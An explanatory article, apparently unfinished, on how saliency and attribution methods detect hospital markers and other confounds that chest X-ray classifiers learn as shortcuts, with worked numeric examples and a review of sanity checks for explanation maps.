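# Using explanations to find spurious correlations in chest X-ray classifiers

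## Hospital markers, confounds and the task of finding them

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a greyscale image of the lungs, heart and ribs, and is the most common medical imaging examination worldwide. Over the past decade, research groups have trained neural networks to classify these images by estimating the probability that each shows pneumonia or some other finding. A network can score well without relying on signs of disease. For example, if one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another and its staff place a distinctive metal letter beside the patient, a network can predict the diagnosis fairly well from the letter alone. Engineers look for such dependence with feature-level explanations, which explain a prediction in terms of pixels, image regions, named concepts or the network's internal features. A well-known kind is the attribution map, or saliency map, a heat map that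 scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the output.

### What the classifier takes in and puts out

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, trained a typical chest X-ray classifier. It takes one radiograph, shrunk to 320 × 320 pixels, and returns a probability for each of 14 observations, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. When a patient has both a frontal and a side view, the model returns the higher of the two probabilities for each observation. It receives no symptoms, blood tests or medical history. Models that predict many findings at once are still standard, and Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, also describe newer foundation models that learn to generate the text of the radiology report.

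The training labels come from reports too. Irvin and colleagues wrote a program that searches each report for mentions of the 14 observations and marks them positive, negative or uncertain. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which for one image (leaving uncertain labels out) is

L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is the label, 1 for present and 0 for absent, p is the network's probability, and the sum runs over the observations. The formula contains labels and probabilities and nothing else. No term in it refers to the place in the image where the evidence lies, so a letter in the corner that predicts the label can lower the loss just as a shadow in the lung can.

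Evidence from outside the lungs is useful to a model for two further reasons. First, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) point out in *PadChest* that doctors diagnose pneumonia with the help of laboratory tests, physical examination and symptoms. Even a perfect reading of the lungs would therefore leave some of the label unexplained, and any feature associated with sicker patients can help explain the rest. Second, an original radiograph measures roughly 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, but many classifiers work on 224 × 224, which is about 1/120 as many pixels. This shrinking usually leaves a bright letter in the corner visible, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that it removes valuable findings and can push a model towards confounding features.

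### How markers and text get onto the image

A marker is a metal token or a piece of burned-in text on the radiograph, such as a left or right label, a hospital code or the word "portable". The left/right label helps prevent surgery on the wrong side of the body. The radiographer either places a lead letter in the X-ray beam before the exposure or adds a digital letter to the image afterwards.

Whether a radiographer uses a lead or a digital marker depends on circumstances. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) examined 421 radiographs from a paediatric imaging department in Adelaide and found digital letters alone on 76.7 per cent and lead letters alone on 20.4 per cent. A correct lead letter, the preferred standard, appeared on 23.5 per cent of the images taken inside the department and on none of the 56 taken with portable machines. The audit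 covered children and all body regions, so its percentages may not hold for adult chest images. Still, every image in the sample with a correct lead letter came from inside the department, and patients who can travel there tend to be less ill than those who cannot.

Burned-in text, by contrast, comes from the imaging machine, which overwrites pixel values to display words such as the patient's position or the time of capture before the image reaches the hospital's archive. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, note that nobody can recover the original image after that. While checking their images for private data, they found text that names the ward, such as "MICU" (a medical intensive care unit), and obscure notes on technique, such as "prt rr slot 11". They used black boxes to cover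 text that might identify a patient, which added another artificial pattern to the pixels.

Markers differ between hospitals because each site has its own tokens, fonts and habits. They also differ between wards. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards used portable machines from Konica Minolta, while the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. Pneumonia was present in 41.1 per cent of the portable inpatient images and 32.8 per cent of the emergency ones. Because the wards used different equipment, an image's appearance was inadvertently correlated with the patient's risk of pneumonia.

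Patient position is a similar confound. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam passes from back to front. For a patient in bed, it passes from front to back. Bustos and colleagues explain that the heart looks larger in the front-to-back view, and that a model trained on too few such images may predict an enlarged heart when only the geometry differs. Cropping the corners of the image would not remove this confound, because it changes the apparent anatomy.

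### Confound, reliance and shortcut

A confound is an image feature that goes with the diagnosis in the data at hand without being evidence of the disease. The first half of that definition has a simple mathematical form. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated when

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The inequality applies to images as well as to text, but it cannot carry the whole definition. A white patch of consolidated lung also changes the probability of pneumonia, and so it should. Only medical knowledge separates the patch from the hospital's letter, which is why a purely statistical search for confounds still needs someone to sort the results.

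A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output. A shortcut is a confound that a model relies on. Usage in the literature is looser. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" for the correlation between artefact and label in the data, whether or not a particular model relies on it, and notes that "artifact", "bias" and "hidden stratification" are also used for much the same problem.

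The looseness matters because it runs three separate claims together:

- The feature is in the image. A person can often confirm this by eye. For subtler traces, engineers train a separate network to name the hospital; the one that Zech and colleagues trained was right on 99.95 per cent of the test images from one site.
- The network encodes the feature. Here the question concerns the diagnostic model itself, and whether its internal activations differ with the marker. Researchers usually check with a probe, a small classifier that they train on those activations.
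- The output depends on the feature. To establish this, someone has to change the marker and compare the predictions.

A classifier can depend on a marker only if it encodes the marker, and it can encode the marker only if the marker is present in the data. But a marker can be present without being encoded, or encoded without affecting the output. Suppose the last layer of a toy network receives two numbers, h₁ for cloudiness in the lung and h₂ for the marker, and returns a probability that rises with w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. If training has set w₂ to zero, a probe on h₂ will detect the marker perfectly, but swapping the marker will not change the output. *UNMASK* builds the same distinction into its notation, in which a trained model may exploit only some of the attributes that correlate with the label.

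Evidence that a classifier relies on a hospital marker is often suggestive but not conclusive. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the radiograph. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained pneumothorax classifiers on CheXpert images and tested them on sets in which all, half or none of the diseased patients had a drain. With the largest training set, the area under the curve, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 with drains, 0.81 with the mixture and 0.77 without. Reliance on the drain would produce this pattern. But the test sets contain different patients, and a lung that a doctor chose to drain may differ in other ways from one left undrained. Adding or removing the drain on the same radiograph would be a stricter test.

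### A model that uses only the marker

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, counting a tie as half. An invented example shows how much a marker can raise it. Hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 images, with pneumonia in 300 of A's and 10 of B's. Every image bears its hospital's token. The model uses only the token, not the lungs, and returns 0.30 for images with A's token and 0.01 for images with B's.

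There are 310 diseased images and 1,690 healthy ones (here simply images without pneumonia), which makes 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 pairs.

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Pairs | Model's ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | correct | 297,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | tie | 105,000 |
| B | B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | tie | 4,950 |
| B | A | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | wrong | 0 |
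| All | All | 523,900 | | 406,950 |

The AUC is 406,950 / 523,900, or about 0.78. In the inequality above, the probability of pneumonia is 0.30 given token A, against 0.155 in the pooled data. The model even passes a calibration check, because 30 per cent of the patients at A and 1 per cent at B have pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from two institutions with pneumonia rates of 34.2 and 1.2 per cent. Ranking the images by institution alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

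An internal test uses unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Suppose the engineer sets aside a random fifth of the images before training. The held-out set has about 60 cases in 200 images from A and 2 in 200 from B, every image still has its token, and the AUC is again 0.78. A larger held-out set would only make that figure more precise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so the score stays high through model selection and evaluation. The engineer cannot tell from the AUC alone whether the model reached 0.78 by examining the lungs.

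Scoring each hospital separately would expose a classifier that only identifies the hospital. It gives all images from hospital A the same output, so every pair is tied and the AUC within A is 0.5. The same is true within B. But an engineer would score the hospitals separately only after guessing that the hospital matters, and a confound can still remain within each hospital, as the Mount Sinai wards show.

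An external test uses images from other hospitals. If all the images from a hospital C have the same unfamiliar token, or none, the marker-only model cannot separate the patients and its AUC falls to 0.5. External tests are therefore much better at catching this kind of failure, but a lower external score can have other causes, such as different labelling rules or a different mix of patients. External tests can also miss a confound that the other hospital shares. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their CheXpert-trained classifiers on images from another institution, the AUC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, because doctors there use chest drains too. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) give the same warning, based on COVID-19 classifiers, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

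Four public collections recur in this research, and a collection used for training in one study is often the external test set in another. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 frontal images with labels for 14 diseases. It extends the database that Wang, Peng and colleagues assembled at the US National Institutes of Health for *ChestX-ray8* (2017). CheXpert has 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. PadChest has more than 160,000 images from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, and physicians labelled 27 per cent of its reports by hand. MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images, with their full reports, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. About a third of the images came from portable machines.

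Each collection comes from one institution, so pooling two of them makes the institution a potential confound. Changing the network is unlikely to help much. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison by Rafferty and Rajan across all four collections, in which no architecture consistently maintained its performance on data from elsewhere. They traced the failures mainly to the datasets.

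### Notice, suspect, test, repair

The engineer's task has four steps. The first is to notice that something other than the disease may be influencing the model, for instance because a heat map is bright over a corner of the image. The second is to form a specific hypothesis, such as that a marker in that corner identifies hospital A, which has more pneumonia. The third is to test the hypothesis by changing the marker on the same radiograph and checking whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping markers between images, and they swapped random patches of equal size as a control because any edit may disturb a network a little. The fourth is to remove the model's reliance on the marker by correcting the training data, altering the training procedure or adjusting the outputs afterwards, and then to repeat the test.

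A heat map can highlight a suspicious region without showing which confound is responsible, so someone who notices the region may still suspect the wrong one. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a heat map for a COVID-19 patient that was bright over the letter R near the top of the image. The researchers could think of several reasons. Newer machines might include the letter more often, hospitals in a badly hit region might share a type of machine, or staff might place the letter differently for patients lying face down. These confounds call for different repairs.

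How hard the steps are depends on whether the confound is known, meaning that the person reading the explanation already suspects that feature. A known confound is tractable because the engineer can label the images for it, score the groups separately and edit the feature out. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues review the methods of searching for unknown confounds and find that each is limited by its reliance on people. Labelling extra subgroups by hand is limited by what the labeller knows. Auditing a model's mistakes depends on the auditor noticing visual differences. Automatic clustering still needs a person to review the clusters, and it works only if the important groups separate in the feature space. The inverted colours and ward-specific text in Mount Sinai's images were easy to see, but Zech and colleagues recognised them only when they went through the images by hand.

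*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) collects evidence that networks can also exploit subtle imaging cues that people do not perceive, and that sex, age or race can act as unintended predictors of the label in chest X-rays. A heat map can direct an engineer to a letter, but it probably helps much less when the cue is spread thinly over the whole image and has no name. An experiment in which the participants already know which marker to look for therefore measures an easier task than an engineer faces with a new model.

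## How explanation methods compute importance, and what that guarantees

Attribution methods differ mainly in what they compare the image with, and that comparison affects whether a marker appears in the heat map at all. A model small enough to work out by hand makes this easier to follow. Its inputs are the cloudiness of the lung, from 0 to 1, and a marker, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its score for pneumonia is

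score = 2 × lung + 5 × marker − 4

For an image with lung = 0.5 and the marker present, the score is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.88. Without the marker, the score is −3 and the probability is 0.05. The model relies on the marker, so a useful explanation should show that.

Engineers usually explain the score rather than the probability, because the probability barely changes once it is close to 0 or 1. They also have to choose which output to explain, since a model that returns 14 observations has 14 different maps for each image. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) advises anyone checking for a visible marker to use images that contain the marker and to explain the class associated with it. The paper used hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, but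 the reasons for its advice come from the formulas, so the advice should also apply to chest X-rays.

### Gradients, smoothed gradients and guided backpropagation

The simplest map is the input gradient, the derivative of the score S with respect to each pixel:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient gives the change in the score per unit of brightness when one pixel becomes very slightly brighter. In the example it is (2, 5) for every image, with or without the marker. It therefore measures how sensitive the model is at the marker's position, not how much a marker contributed to a particular score. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, and a marker that affects the score tends to appear as a cluster of bright specks in and around the letter, with noise elsewhere. Many programs plot absolute values. *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook on small chest X-rays of children,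 points out that this hides whether a pixel supports or suppresses the predicted class.

The gradient can also miss a marker completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is higher than at x = 0. Similarly, slightly dimming a very bright metal letter might not change a network's prediction, even though removing the letter would.

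SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the image, each with random noise gᵢ added:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ)

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image describes the model's sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of the image instead of at one point. The map has fewer specks, and a marker usually looks more compact. In a flat region, however, the average is still zero unless the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the region. In the function above, with x = 2 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, practically every copy still has a gradient of zero.

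Guided backpropagation alters the calculation itself. Networks compute gradients backwards, layer by layer. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active for this image. The guided version also discards every negative gradient on the way:

R_l = 1[R_(l+1) > 0] × 1[f_l > 0] × R_(l+1)

Here f_l is the unit's activation, R_(l+1) is the gradient arriving from the layer above, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is no longer the derivative of the score, and it is hard to say exactly what it measures. Roughly, it shows which pixels contribute to the score through positive links alone. The maps are crisp, and a marker appears as a clean outline of the letter. A marker that lowers the score, such as the token of a hospital with little pneumonia, may be missing from the map because its influence passes through negative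 links.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients deal with the flat region by following the model along a whole path. The engineer picks a baseline image x′, often a black one, and fades it gradually into the real image x. The method adds up the gradients on the way and multiplies by the total change in each pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

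The method divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. For the flat function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire change in the function's output. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total attribution within 5 per cent of the difference in scores, and they recommend checking that the two roughly match.

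In one study of retinal photographs, attributions were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them. A marker on a radiograph may likewise have attributions of one sign along its edges and the opposite sign inside.

For a linear model, the gradient is constant, so the formula reduces to the weight times the input's difference from the baseline. Against a black baseline, where both inputs are zero, the lung gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the marker gets 5 × 1 = 5. They add up to 6, the difference between the image's score of 2 and the baseline's score of −4.

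Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. Black suits this purpose for photographs of objects, but on a radiograph it shows that little stood between the X-ray tube and the detector. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is also zero wherever the image is black, so the map assigns no importance to the black boxes that cover patient details in MIMIC-CXR, even if the model relies on them. Rescaling can also change what a baseline of zeros represents. *When Explanations Lie* rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which makes zero mid-grey and −1 black. An engineer who leaves a program's baseline at zero may therefore be comparing with grey without realising it.

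Expected gradients replace the single baseline with many. DeGrave and colleagues used this method on their COVID-19 classifiers, drawing each baseline x′ at random from a background collection D and each position α on the path at random between 0 and 1:

φᵢ(x) = E [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

The attributions now add up to the image's score minus the average score of the background images. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives this result for random baselines in general. The map therefore explains why the image's score differs from the background average. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative training images as the background, which suits a search for markers specific to COVID-positive images.

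Suppose the background images have an average lung value of 0.3 and 80 per cent of them carry the marker. In the linear example, the marker's importance is then 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 when it is present and 5 × (0 − 0.8) = −4 when it is absent.

| Image (lung 0.5) | Compared with | Lung gets | Marker gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With marker | Black image | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| With marker | Background, 80% with marker | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
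| Without marker | Black image | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without marker | Background, 80% with marker | 0.4 | −4 | −3.6 |

All four rows use the same model, which gives the marker a weight of 5. With a black baseline, the marker gets the largest attribution in the map when it is present and 0 when it is missing. With the background images as the baseline, a common marker gets only a fifth of its former attribution when it is present. When it is missing, the empty corner gets a strongly negative attribution, the largest in magnitude in the map. If every background image contained the marker, an image with it would show 0 there. The baseline therefore determines whether the map shows a marker or its absence. An engineer who suspects a marker that nearly all of a hospital's images share should compare with black or with images from elsewhere. To find out whether a missing marker matters, the engineer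 needs a background that contains it.

The effect is weaker on actual radiographs because the comparison is pixel by pixel and staff do not place the letter in exactly the same spot each time. For several radiographs, DeGrave and colleagues repeated the calculation with a background from their external dataset and obtained similar maps. But both backgrounds consisted of real chest X-rays, so the check does not show how much a black baseline would have changed the maps.

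### What the axioms guarantee

When a map looks odd, the fault may lie with the model, with the attribution method or with the unnatural images that a test of the map creates. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could separate these causes. They decided instead to list properties, or axioms, that any reasonable method should have, and to look for a method that has them. Integrated gradients satisfy these six:

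- Sensitivity (a): if the image and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b), also called dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend at all gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their internal layers differ.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
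- Completeness: the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′).
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a), as the flat function shows, and so does guided backpropagation. Any method that accumulates gradients along a path from the baseline to the image satisfies the first five axioms. The main theorem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* is that, among these methods, only the one that uses the straight path also preserves symmetry. Such results generally aim to impose enough axioms that a single method remains, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes.

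Even as the only method left, integrated gradients is not a reliable detector of markers. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' own examples, with the variables given medical names, shows why. Suppose the score is min(shadow, marker), so that it is high only when both are high. The shadow is 1, the marker is 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. The shadow is the smaller number all along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it 1 and the marker 0. Yet the model relies on the marker, since removing it lowers the score from 1 to 0. This result breaks no axiom. A rival method, which introduces the features one at a time and averages over every order, gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer to the other, but the second is more useful to someone looking for markers.

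DeGrave and colleagues wrote that path methods are "provably guaranteed to attribute importance to important pixels" and to give none to unimportant ones. The second half follows from sensitivity (b), provided "unimportant" means that the pixel never affects the output. But the min example and a marker present in every background image are both counterexamples to the first half.

Even a correct attribution cannot identify a confound, because the axioms refer only to a function, an input and a baseline, and not to the disease or how the hospital made the image. If the labels "lung" and "marker" in the linear example were swapped, the calculation would be the same, but the large attribution would now show the model relying on the lung, as it should. In a model that sorts written questions by the type of answer they need, integrated gradients picked out the name "charles" as a trigger for yes/no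 questions. Sundararajan and colleagues recognised this as an undesirable correlation because they knew that the name has nothing to do with the type of answer.

### Class activation maps and the resolution limit

Class activation maps start from the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. In many networks the final step averages each grid and combines the averages with weights w_k for the class in question. Applying the same weights before averaging gives the map:

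M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k Aᵏ(i, j)

The average of M over all Z cells equals the score, apart from a constant, so each cell has a definite share in the prediction. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks that do not end in this way. It computes the weights from gradients and removes negative values at the end:

α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

M(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k Aᵏ(i, j) )

Both versions show which areas of the image raised the score through the last layer's patterns. A marker appears as a smooth, warm-colored blob over the corner where it sits. Because of the final ReLU, Grad-CAM shows only regions that push the score up. A token from a hospital with little pneumonia lowers the score, so it is missing from the pneumonia map, but the engineer can recover it by explaining the negative of the score.

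The grids are coarse because DenseNet-121, the network that DeGrave and colleagues used, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32. A radiograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 map. An adult chest image covers roughly 35 by 43 centimetres, so each cell spans about 5 or 6 centimetres, which is wider than most lead letters. Programs then enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the radiograph, which makes the map look finer than it is. A blob in the upper corner may come from the letter, the shoulder beside it or the edge of the image. Each cell also depends on pixels well outside its square, so the blob need not be centred on its cause.

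A Grad-CAM map can fail to highlight a small marker that strongly affects the prediction. In one marked example from *When Explanations Lie*, greying out the marker corners lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia from 1.00 to 0.40, but only 2 per cent of the Grad-CAM attribution lay inside the marker. The marker covered 1.6 per cent of the image, so a uniform map would have placed 1.6 per cent of its attribution there.

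Larger inputs help somewhat. With the same architecture, the CheXpert model's 320-pixel images give a 10 × 10 grid, although each cell is still 32 pixels wide. Newer transformer networks divide the image into patches. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), which does not deal with X-rays, the maps for a common model of this type have a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell is 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. Another remedy, guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the coarse map by a guided-backpropagation map, which supplies all the fine detail.

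### Hiding segments: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

A more direct approach is to hide part of the image and run the model again. Occlusion does this one region R at a time:

importance of R = S(x) − S(x with R hidden)

In the linear example, occlusion with a black patch over the marker gives 5. In the min example, occlusion gives 1 to the shadow and 1 to the marker, because covering either one drops the score from 1 to 0. These values add up to 2, although the whole score is 1, so occlusion identifies both features but does not divide the score between them.

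LIME hides many regions at once. It first divides the radiograph into segments of similar brightness. It then makes a large number of copies, each with a random selection of segments replaced by a plain fill, and records the score of every copy. Let zⱼ be 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if hidden. LIME fits a linear formula

g(z) = φ₀ + Σⱼ φⱼ zⱼ

by minimising Σ π(z) [S(x_z) − g(z)]², where x_z is the altered copy and the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients φⱼ rank the segments by how well their presence predicts the score of similar images. If the marker has a segment to itself, it appears as one solid patch, and with a black fill the linear example again gives it 5. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME does not guarantee sensitivity, because the altered copies may all stay within a flat part of the function.

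SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Let v(T) be the score when only the segments in the set T are visible, out of m in total. The value for segment j is

φⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

with the sum running over all sets T that leave out j. This is the average change in the score when segment j appears, over every order in which the segments could appear, and it produces the ½ and ½ of the min example. Exact calculation is expensive. Even 20 segments have about a million subsets, so programs sample them or group the segments. Many of the partly hidden images also look unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could create artefacts of its own.

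Segments also limit resolution, but the limit depends on the shape of the feature. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested SHAP on chest X-rays and found that it detected a small hospital tag very well but struggled with thin vertical lines. They reason that a single segment is more likely to cover a small tag completely. A line running down the image crosses many segments, each of which also contains ribs or lung. The fill that replaces a hidden segment acts as a baseline, so filling a black box with black changes nothing and gives the box no importance.

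### Named concepts and influential training images

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, drops the map and asks about a concept that the engineer names, such as "hospital tag". The engineer collects images that show the tag and random images that do not, passes them all through the network, and records the activations h at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The direction v at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, and moving the activations along v makes them more tag-like. For each image of the chosen class, TCAV computes the slope of the score in that direction:

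slope(x) = ∇ₕS · v

The TCAV score is the share of images in which this slope is positive. Engineers compare it with scores from random image sets, since a random direction can score high by chance. The output is a bar chart with one bar per concept. If the classifier relied on a hospital tag, the chart would show a tall bar for "hospital tag", but only if someone had supplied images of the tag.

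The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's slope along the concept direction, not on its size. Suppose the layer's two activations are the lung and marker values from the linear example. The slope along the marker direction is then 5 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, and it would still be 1 if the marker weight were 0.01 instead of 5.

Poorly chosen concept images can also produce a false positive. Suppose a model has a weight of 2 on the lung and 0 on the tag. If the tagged images come from a hospital with sicker patients, the linear classifier may learn a direction that mixes the two features, such as v = (0.6, 0.8). The slope along v is then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in every image, so the TCAV score for the tag is 1 even though the tag has no effect on the model's output. Building the concept set from pairs of the same radiograph, with and without the tag, would avoid this.

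Influence functions look for the source of a prediction in the training data. They estimate how the loss L on a test image would change if training had given slightly more weight to one particular training image z:

influence(z) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The engineer sees the highest-ranked training images. A marker the model relies on would recur across these images.

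The linear example shows why the choice of test image matters. If we replace H with the identity matrix, leave out the constant, and compare two training images with the same label and prediction error, their ranking depends only on the sum of the products of their inputs with the matching inputs of the test image. Suppose the test image has lung 0.5 and the marker. Training image P also has lung 0.5 and the marker, while Q has lung 1 and no marker. P scores 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and Q scores 0.5, so P ranks first even though Q shows more disease. Without the marker in the test image, P falls to 0.25 while Q stays at 0.5. This fits the advice of Adebayo and colleagues in their 2022 study to compute the ranking for an image that contains the suspected marker. But the gallery consists of whole radiographs, and those at the top may also share a posture, a sex or a type of machine, so the viewer must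 work out which shared feature matters.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Most people judge a heat map by how it looks, but very different models can produce maps that look alike. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks for this problem and applied them to photographs, handwritten digits and small images of clothing.

The first check replaces a trained photograph classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer back to the input, and recomputes the map after each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning ought to change. The second check shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

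Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when weights were randomized, whichever layers were affected. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula comes from the image and does not depend on the model. The ranking by signed value, however, lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

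Guided-backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model. To explain this, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active, and that pattern changes at edges. The metal letters used as hospital markers have some of the sharpest edges on a radiograph, so a map that mostly traces edges will probably outline them whether or not the model relies on them.

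In an earlier paper on these checks, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues claimed that random networks produce maps visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly responded in *A Note about* (2018). Beneath each map they printed the sum of the raw integrated-gradient scores, which approximates the difference between the network's scores for the digit and for a black image. Adebayo and colleagues replied in their later paper, acknowledging that their rescaled pictures usually cannot show this sum but maintaining that it would not affect how people perceive the maps. Both sides have a point, because the sum contains information about the model that the picture loses, but an engineer scanning radiographs for odd bright spots generally has only the picture.

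*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiments and also found that the signed ranking of integrated gradients lost nearly all correlation after the first randomised layer. Every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified produced different explanations when the weights were randomised.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different objection, that the choice of task may have confounded the original results. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, explanations of a trained and an untrained model may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore combined several objects in one image, for example a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these tasks, plain and guided backpropagation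 both highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the sanity check. The paper still accepts the principle that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output does not depend on that model.

A radiograph with lungs, a heart and a marker is more like these multi-object images than an image of a single digit, so the result somewhat supports guided backpropagation. But it is not enough to recommend the method, because Sun and colleagues found that on chest X-rays it highlighted planted confounds to a similar degree whether or not the model relied on them.

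Passing the checks is only weak evidence that a method explains the model. A method that returned random noise seeded by the model's weights would pass the first check. Researchers can also design a method to pass the checks, as in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). Failing is more informative, because a map that does not depend on the weights cannot explain what the model learned.

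Recent papers treat randomisation checks as a complement to other tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticisms in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) but still uses weight randomisation as a "complementary diagnostic tool". Randomising the last three layers barely changed the explanations from one of its own methods. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes at least one randomisation check and a separate measure of faithfulness, such as deleting the highest-scoring pixels and tracking the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that deletion results depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the true one.

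*When Explanations Lie* compares plain-gradient maps from different networks on a single chest X-ray. The trained network's map had a correlation of 0.04 with the map from a random network, 0.34 when only the final classifier layers were random, and 0.09 when only the feature layers were random. The correlation was 0.03 with the map from a network trained on shuffled labels, but that network's training accuracy was only about 54 per cent, so unlike the networks in the 2018 experiments it had not memorised the labels.

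## Case studies of trained models: pneumonia and COVID-19

Case studies start with a working diagnostic model when nobody yet knows what it has learned, unlike randomisation checks, which test an explanation method on networks that researchers have deliberately scrambled. The two most detailed case studies concern pneumonia and COVID-19, and in both, much of the evidence for a shortcut came from sources other than heat maps.

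### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

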